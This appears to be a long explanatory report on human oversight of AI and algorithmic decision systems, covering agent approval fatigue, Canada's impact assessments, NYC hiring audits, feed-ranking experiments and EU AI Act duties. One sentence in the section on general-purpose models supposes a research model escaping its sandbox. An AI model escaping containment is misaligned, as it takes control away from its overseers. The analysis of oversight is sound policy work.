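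To break this cycle, Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers reserve human attention for decisions that need it. The agent could work freely within set limits, ask before consequential actions, and group related changes for review. Software would check whatever requires no judgment. Employers would provide breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that overseers do not benefit from approving the agent's work.

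They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance. Staff who know about it can also get around it by waiting before they click.

If only six of the agent's 600 hourly actions need approval, the caseworker can spend five minutes on each and still have half an hour left. But steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. The agent might read a claimant's file, summarise it and put the summary in a letter to her landlord, and only the last step would look wrong. Reviewing the whole batch shows how the steps connect, but the review has to happen before the letter goes out.

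Mitchell and colleagues' paper bases its argument on other research and contains no new experiment. Its evidence that people lose skills comes largely from people *using* AI, for example to write essays, and from developers' own accounts of boredom. Someone whose whole job is to look for an agent's errors might keep those skills or even improve them. The training cycle is also a prediction, and nobody has yet demonstrated it from start to finish. Approval fatigue is better supported, and it is enough to justify asking for fewer, more important approvals.

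Mitchell and colleagues argue against assuming that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of a plan while it unfolds. They also reject the idea that better explanations will be enough, since a tired person may not read them. Both arguments are reasonable, but finding out how much people can adapt will take long studies of real work, and very few exist.

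### Three months of periodic review

People can review records of a model's actions later instead of approving the actions as they happen. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous correction. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of review in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, alongside their usual teaching and grading. The assistant was a chat program, not an agent, but Faas and colleagues expect such reviews to become common for agents because reviews can cover far more activity than real-time supervision.

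The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students. The tutors read anonymised conversations and, for at least five a week, wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, gave the tutors four questionnaires and ran workshops after six and twelve weeks. In week nine, they made it possible for tutors to filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their feedback. They also used the tutors' feedback to change the assistant's instructions, so that it explained context more briefly and gave away less in its hints.

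The workload was manageable, and the tutors had plenty of freedom in how they did the work. They still found it repetitive, and one said it was "like a chore". The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback first, so none of it affected the assistant until week nine. Filtering helped by letting tutors choose more interesting conversations, and sharing gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight felt more competent at the task after the changes. But the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference, and the single update to the assistant did not convince them.

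These results come from eight people who used the new features for about three weeks at the end of term, when their other work was probably increasing. All six changes arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so the study shows how the tutors experienced reviewing but not how well they did it.

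Its most useful finding is that nobody had told the tutors exactly how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Two conscientious tutors can likewise read the same conversation and ask for opposite corrections. A better screen can show reviewers where they disagree, but someone with authority over the assistant has to decide how much help a hint should give.

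## How are a model's effects on society measured and reviewed?

The benefits agency's monthly charts show how many investigations find an overpayment, but not who went without money during an investigation or how many lone parents stopped claiming because they feared being investigated. To oversee such effects, people have to forecast them before the model goes into use, measure them afterwards and decide what to do about the results. Even with perfect measurements, they would still have to judge how much harm to one group is acceptable in exchange for a benefit to everyone else.

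### Canada's questionnaire

An impact assessment is a structured forecast, made before a system is used, of whom it may affect and how. Canada introduced one for federal departments' automated decision systems in 2019, and the EU's AI Act will require some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the Canadian version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the data, the people affected, how long a decision's effects last, and whether they are reversible. A department answers the questions when design begins and again before launch, then publishes the final results.

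With $R$ for the risk points and $M$ for the safeguard points, the score is

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}R & \text{if } M<0.8\times 77\\ 0.85\,R & \text{if } M\ge 0.8\times 77\end{cases}$$

A score of up to 25% of the 169 points puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV.

The level determines how much a human must do. Under the 2024 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at Level I or II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points where people can intervene, and a human must make the final decision. The department's most senior official must also approve the launch of a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve the launch of a Level IV system.

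Suppose the benefits agency's model gets 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the agency also gets 62 points for safeguards, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the model drops to Level II. The agency then no longer needs a human to make the final decision, even though its answers about risk are the same.

That would be reasonable if the safeguards worked, but the questionnaire mostly establishes that they exist. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) makes this criticism, noting that the assessment asks whether a department has documented processes for unexpected effects, but not about the design choices that might cause them. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the June 2025 update added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. The questionnaire still instructs departments to choose the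 lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, which is hard to defend. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it lowers a department's score for not knowing the answer.

The remedy also fits the problem badly. A high score usually means that a system could harm many people or particular groups, but the directive requires a person to be in charge of each decision. That person can't detect unequal treatment of a group, such as lone parents, from a single file.

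### How departments have used it

Five years after the directive began, departments had published just 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The federal government's first AI register, from November 2025, lists 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of these are for internal use, so many probably need no assessment, and 18 out of 409 is not a compliance rate. The register doesn't make it easy to calculate a better one. It describes what the systems can do in some detail but leaves out much of the human judgment, training and uncertainty involved in using them.

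The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers even systems that only help an officer who makes the final decision. Departments have sometimes read it more narrowly. In 2021 the Globe and Mail reported that the Department of National Defence had used AI services in a recruitment campaign for executives without completing an assessment.

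The immigration department, IRCC, reported in *CIMM* (2023), a parliamentary briefing, that it had a perfect score for compliance and had published more assessments than any other department. To see what this meant for applicants, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared IRCC's assessment of a system that sorts visitor-visa applications by risk with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

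The assessment emphasises transparency, procedural safeguards and limited effects. The applicants could not tell how officials judged their files, so they pieced together theories from each other's refusals and waiting times. How exposed they felt depended on where they came from, even though the assessment describes one procedure for everybody. They also experienced waiting as a harm in itself. The questionnaire includes a question about how long a decision's effects last, but an applicant who misses a funeral while waiting has been harmed before any decision. People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants, and the study cannot show how much of the delay the sorting system caused, but it identifies effects that officials could have asked about.

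Delay is easy to overlook when a model only decides whose case is handled first. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that prioritises recalculations of unemployment benefits gives the model 30 risk points. That puts it at Level I, with no outside review and no notice to claimants. Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, but this safeguard only helps people who know there is something to ask about.

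Older kinds of impact assessment have had similar trouble. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review of regulatory, environmental and health assessments, reports that officials often start late and do the minimum. Canada's requirement to start at the design stage should help with lateness, but someone still has to compare the forecasts with what happened to find out whether they were accurate.

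### When cost stands in for illness

The best-known measurement of this kind concerns a commercial model that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically considered for the extra care.

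At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The two groups would have been about equally ill if the score measured medical need. To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

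The cause was that the developers had trained the model on a proxy label, the cost of a patient's care. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against that label would have revealed no problem. The label of the first Epic sepsis model had a similar fault.

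Changing the label greatly reduced the disparity. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores if the label was cost and 26.7% if it was the number of active chronic conditions. The company that sold the original model repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and a label that combined health with cost shrank that gap by 84%.

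The number of diagnosed chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the measured one. The researchers partly checked this with test results such as blood pressure.

An outcome audit like this one requires the scores and an independent measure of what they are supposed to represent. The benefits agency could run one by comparing lone parents with other claimants who have the same score, but it would have to investigate a random sample of each group with equal care.

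### New York's hiring audits

Many audits examine only whom a system selects, because data on selections are much easier to obtain than data on outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires such audits. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have them independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

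The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 30% of white applicants, the highest rate for any group, and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is $21/30=0.70$. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

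The ratio doesn't account for qualifications, and it can hide a problem if the auditor combines data from several employers, which the city's rules allow under certain conditions. In this invented example, two employers use the same tool.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.00 |
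| Both together | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.84 |

Employer A selects women half as often as men, but when its figures are combined with employer B's, they show a small disadvantage for men and pass the usual test. This happens because most of the women applied to employer B, which selects far more people. Auditors have a lot of freedom in choices such as whether to combine figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules mostly let them decide how to get access to the tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They may even leave out certain historical data if the published results disclose the omission.

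Few employers have published audit reports or notices about their AI hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. A crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same model and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. *Null Compliance* is named for the situation in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law, has no such tool or has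 decided that its tool doesn't count.

An employer can therefore avoid New York's audit by stating that a recruiter weighs the score as one factor among several. Canada's directive prevents this by also covering systems that only assist a human decision-maker. New York's rule depends on recruiters having as much influence as employers state, and the experiments on people who review recommendations give good reason to doubt that they do.

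Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by that measure, but employers with bad results also had a reason to withhold them. A year of fines at the maximum daily rate comes to $547,500 ($1,500 times 365), while publishing a ratio of 0.70 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

The New York State Comptroller later checked how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. It also relied on complaints, but 75%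 of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. This should improve enforcement, but it won't show whether the law has reduced discrimination. Determining that would require information about what the tools did before the audits and what recruiters did with the scores.

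### Experiments on social media feeds

Audits of outcomes and selections compare groups under one system, so they can't show how people would have fared under a different one. This limitation matters most for systems that rank posts or news, where there is no label like "overpaid" to check against. Researchers can measure the effect of a different ranking by showing it to randomly chosen people.

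Meta and academics ran the largest such experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, showed some users the newest posts first for three months instead of the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, including those who kept their normal feeds. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other party did not detectably change.

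A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), cut the content users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes fixed in advance.

These results are strong evidence against a large effect on individuals within three months. However, *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that emergency measures Facebook took around the election had reduced misinformation in the normal feed, which served as the comparison. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

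*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment on X that did find an effect, and that needed no cooperation from the company. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds, used a language model to identify posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and moved those posts up or down. Over ten days during the 2024 election campaign, feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer among people who saw fewer of these posts and colder among those who saw more. The researchers compare this shift to about three years of the long-term trend in such feelings in the United States.

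The difference from the Facebook results may come from what the researchers changed. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds others, along with more political content, and these effects could cancel out. The X experiment changed one kind of post and little else. It was also short, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with the earlier findings. In 2023, the researchers assigned almost 5,000 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but switching it off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed afterwards. If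 Facebook's ranking worked similarly, an experiment that turned it off for three months would have underestimated the effects of years of use.

### What experiments on individuals miss

All of these experiments changed some people's feeds and left the rest of the world as it was. This is a problem when one person's treatment affects someone else. A simple model of a person's outcome is

$$y=a+bT+cp$$

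where $T$ is 1 for someone who gets the new ranking and 0 for someone who doesn't, and $p$ is the share of the population who get it. An experiment compares people with $T=1$ and $T=0$ at the same $p$, so it measures $b$. If the company introduces the ranking for everybody, the average outcome changes by $b+c$.

Suppose a job site has 1,000 applicants for 100 vacancies, and moves 100 randomly chosen applicants up in employers' search results. Of these, 20 (20%) find a job. The other 900 applicants get the remaining 80 jobs (8.9%). The experiment shows a gain of 11.1 percentage points, but if the site moved everyone up in the same way, 10% would find a job, the same as before. Here $c$ is $-11.1$ percentage points and cancels the whole gain.

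Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, measured this kind of displacement in France. They randomised the share of young job seekers offered intensive help in each of 235 local labour markets, from none to all. Some of the recipients' gains came from displacing job seekers who did not receive help. The programme used counsellors rather than an algorithm, but the same design would suit a ranking model that covers many separate towns.

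In public debate, $c$ may make the total effect larger. A person with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who are writing for the algorithm. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents about a 2018 change to its ranking. One Polish party's social media team told the company that the change had raised the share of negative posts in its output from half to 80%. That is one team's own estimate, but if many parties did the same, even people without a Facebook account would live with more hostile politics, and comparisons between individual users could not reveal that effect.

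Randomising whole towns or countries would capture more of these effects but would leave far fewer units to compare. A company can easily assign 40,000 users to different feeds, but the EU has only 27 countries, and their citizens read each other's posts. For the largest effects, researchers will probably have to combine experiments with before-and-after comparisons and accept considerable uncertainty.

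### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including the risks from their ranking systems. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The companies must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find and pay an outside auditor to check their work. The European Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

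The company also has to assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. In April 2024, for example, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded users with points for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, especially the risk of addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards, and in August it made a legally binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently, without having to admit that they were harmful. The case was much quicker than one that depended on measuring addiction, because the lack of a prior risk assessment was sufficient.

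Judging an assessment's quality takes longer. Companies write their own assessments and know far more about their systems than the people who read the assessments. In February 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok had not properly assessed how features such as endless scrolling and autoplay might harm users' wellbeing. TikTok had the right to respond before any final decision.

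The act's rules on data access are meant to reduce this advantage. Researchers can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. Since 29 October 2025 they have also been able to apply to national regulators for access to internal data, if their project concerns a systemic risk in the EU. The Commission's examples of such data include results from a platform's own tests of new features. These results could be more useful than another outside experiment, because platforms test changes to their rankings all the time.

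Platforms have resisted even the simpler form of access. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for violations involving its paid verification badges and advertisement archive. Two months earlier, the Commission had announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made researchers use burdensome procedures that often left them with incomplete data. The early enforcement thus dealt largely with what outsiders may see, which is a sensible place to start because the Commission can hardly challenge a company's account of its effects on elections without independent evidence.

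### Society-in-the-loop

Better evidence can show what a change would do, but someone still has to decide whether to make it. The benefits agency could investigate 5% of lone parents and 5% of everyone else, which would mean investigating 1,000 fewer lone parents than now and 1,000 more other households. Suppose the investigations it drops would have found 250 overpayments a year and the ones it adds would find 150. Equal treatment by this measure would then leave 100 more overpayments undetected each year.

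Rahwan (2018), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, proposes that when a system affects many groups with conflicting interests, those groups should negotiate its goals. He describes the idea as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. An individual reviewer can judge whether a system did its task well, but the affected groups first have to agree on what the task is. One of his examples is a self-driving car that must trade its passengers' safety against that of pedestrians. People would have to settle which values matter, who benefits and who loses. They would then have to turn the agreement into something engineers can implement and monitor whether the system follows it.

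The proposal fills a gap in the idea of human-in-command, which does not specify who should be in command. In practice, the management of the organisation that wants the system is usually in command.

Negotiating an agreement is harder than running a survey. A survey can collect preferences from millions of people, but adding up their answers does not produce an agreement, and a majority may be content to leave a minority worse off. Lone parents are a tenth of the agency's claimants and would lose any simple vote. Their negotiators need time, information and probably payment. They also need a way to refuse, since otherwise the agency can consult them and carry on as planned.

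Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried something close to Rahwan's idea on a small scale in *WeBuildAI*. A Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, had to decide which organisation should receive each donation of food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each compared pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers used their answers to build a model of each participant's priorities. For each donation, the system used every model to rank the possible recipients and counted the rankings as votes. On past data, it distributed food more evenly than the staff had, without lengthening the volunteers' journeys. It helped that everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it, whereas claimants and a ministry trying to recover money have fewer aims in common.

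### Whether participation changes decisions

Most participation is more limited. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers and found that projects mostly consulted people about particular features and rarely shared the power to decide what to build, or whether to build it.

Public consultation can have small, traceable effects on how a model is trained. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model, and trained an experimental model on the results. For Claude 3, released the following year, Anthropic added one principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used in training. The company chose which principle to adopt. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer document.

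Protest has sometimes led a government to abandon a model's results. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled school exams in England, the exams regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades. The model lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and four days after the results came out the government went back to the teachers' grades. Hundreds of thousands of people saw the harm on the same day and could compare results with their classmates, whereas benefit claimants selected by a model receive their letters separately and may never meet anyone else it selected. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare recipients objected to a fraud model before its trial, but the city went ahead and abandoned the model only after the trial produced poor results.

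In cases like these, it is hard to tell whether participation led to a decision, because other pressures usually act at the same time. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community-based assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, California. A front-page newspaper article revealed the pilot while the assessment was still under way. They consider how the organisation responds to the evidence to be the most important question about any such assessment.

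Canada's questionnaire gives departments little reason to respond to objections. Consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 points for safeguards, and a department needs 62 points for the 15% reduction. A department that consults nobody can still score up to 67 points and get the full reduction. A better rule would withhold the reduction until the department has published each objection from the people affected, along with the change it made in response or its reason for making none.

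## What does the law require at each level?

Canada's directive covers federal departments, and New York City's audit law covers hiring tools used in the city. The EU's AI Act applies to both companies and public bodies, and its rules for high-risk systems range from the choice of training data to effects on people's rights. Article 14, on human oversight, concerns only the period when a system is in use, so most duties at the other levels are in other articles.

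The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A hospital that buys a sepsis model is a deployer. A benefits agency that commissions a ranking model and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits. The agency's ranking of claims is probably high-risk, but a bank's fraud score probably isn't, because the entry on credit scoring exempts the detection of financial fraud.

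Adding a human reviewer usually does not take a system out of the Act's high-risk category. Article 14 expressly covers systems that give recommendations for people to decide on, and Article 26 covers those that "assist in making decisions". Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, such as a model that scores each claimant from personal data.

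In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, they clarify general classification criteria, including human involvement, a system's intended purpose and the exemption in Article 6(3). But Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft deals only with classification. It may help a provider decide whether Article 14 applies, but not what counts as effective oversight once it does. The Commission has promised separate guidance on compliance.

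The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. On 20 November 2026, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* gave the same dates and advised companies not to count on another extension, because the dates no longer depend on anything else being ready.

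A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that starts using a credit model in November 2027 and makes no significant change to its design would not have to comply with Article 14. If retraining counted as a significant change, the lender would have a reason not to retrain the model when it drifts. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if their design does not change, and the original Act gave them until August 2030.

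### Article 14, clause by clause

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires a provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider must therefore add oversight to an accurate, well-tested model and can't use it to excuse a bad one. Paragraph 2 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a caseworker treating a high score as proof of fraud.

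Paragraph 3 allows two kinds of measures, which must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that shows the claimant's file next to the score. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on the number of files per day.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies the list to the benefits agency and matches it with the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. The examples and matches are inferences.

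| Ability in paragraph 4 | Example at the agency | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Knowing that scores are unreliable for recent movers | Epistemic access |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Having seen wrong scores that colleagues accepted | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that 0.46 estimates what an investigator would find | Epistemic access |
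| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system | Cancelling an investigation | Causal power |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Switching off the ranking without stopping payments | Causal power |

None of the abilities on the list addresses the fourth condition, fitting intentions. A caseworker whose bonus depends on opening investigations could have all five abilities and still approve every investigation. The paragraph also doesn't require anyone to approve each output. A system that acts by default satisfies (d) and (e) if people can reverse its outputs and stop it, provided that this is enough oversight for the risk.

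Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly identify 100 visitors as banned fans, and a checker mistakenly confirms 10% of false matches. One checker would confirm 10 of them, and two independent checkers would both confirm one. Separate checks matter because the number would stay close to 10 if the second checker saw the first one's answer and usually went along with it. Article 12 also requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified a match.

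EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these uses, a false match can lead to an arrest, as it did in Detroit. Under Article 26, police who search recorded footage for a suspect still generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours, and they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

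### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer may otherwise organise the work as it likes. The article sets no minimum time per case, so regulators and courts would have to decide whether 2.4 minutes per file is compatible with "necessary support".

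The deployer must also monitor the system in operation. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. The manager who has to explain to the ministry why she switched off the ranking model could cite this duty.

Deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for detecting problems in small groups. The hospital that needed about 1,030 confirmed diagnoses to detect a rise in one group's error rate would have only 240 after six months. If it deleted each log after six months, it might never have enough predictions to review. Data protection law can limit how long the hospital keeps its logs, which is a reason to store aggregate results separately.

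Some duties in Article 26 are owed to the people affected. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system, which at least lets them ask questions about it.

*Article 72* also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale, throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. A provider with hundreds of customers can find problems that no single hospital could, such as a sepsis model that works well in one place and no better than chance in another. But much of the data has to come from deployers, and police forces may withhold sensitive operational data. The Commission's template for the plan is due by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers of Annex III systems three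 months to use it.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it. Each hospital using the first Epic sepsis model had to decide for itself whether to stop.

### Assessing effects on rights

Article 27 requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring model does not have this duty, although recruitment is a high-risk use.

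The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the deployer to describe the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so. The deployer must also identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer. Finally, it must describe its oversight measures and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The benefits agency would have to name lone parents as a group, and delayed payments as a harm, before it sent the first letter.

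The 2026 amendment makes some of this work easier. Many deployers must already assess risks to personal data, and the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets them refer to that assessment or copy parts of it. But an assessment of risks to personal data may cover little of the harm to families who go without money for two months.

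The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority. It does not have to wait for approval, and the article does not require it to consult the people affected. Green's proposal goes much further by letting an elected body reject the tool. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year.

### Rules that reach training

Several articles apply to high-risk systems before anyone uses them, and Article 10, on data, is the most important for a learned predictor. In Osborne Clarke's text of the article, the provider's practices must cover labelling, possible biases, gaps in the data and "the formulation of assumptions" about what the data are supposed to measure and represent.

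That clause addresses proxy labels. The benefits agency would have to write down its assumption that the overpayments investigators found are representative of all overpayments. Someone who knew how thoroughly the investigators had searched one district could then challenge that assumption. The hospital model that predicted cost instead of illness relied on a similar assumption, which would have looked doubtful once written down.

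Article 9 requires a risk-management process over the system's whole life. The provider must test the system before it goes on the market, and during development as appropriate, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined in advance. Under Article 17, the provider's quality-management system must include procedures for labelling data and for tests during development, and must set out which managers and staff are responsible. The two articles specify what the provider must examine and record, but neither requires a person to watch a training run or lets a regulator stop one. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance.

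The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the computation is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that the model will meet it. Since developers plan the computation beforehand, the notice can be due before training gets that far.

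Providers of these models must test them, protect them against theft and attack, report serious incidents and reduce systemic risks. Article 55 includes risks that stem from a model's development, so it covers training more directly than Article 14. These duties have applied since August 2025, and according to Legal 500, the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. It is less clear how the duties fit with the Act's general exemption for research and development before a model reaches the market. They might not cover a research model that escapes its sandbox but that nobody meant to sell.

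Providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the part of the code about who manages systemic risk. A provider that follows the code must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because someone checking a safety case for a training run can do little without the means to test the checkpoints. OpenAI nearly separates ownership from assurance by having both an accountable senior leader and a separate dissent report, but the code lets the company choose who holds each responsibility.

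### When the score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a much older rule on automated decisions, which applies now. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person usually keeps safeguards such as the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

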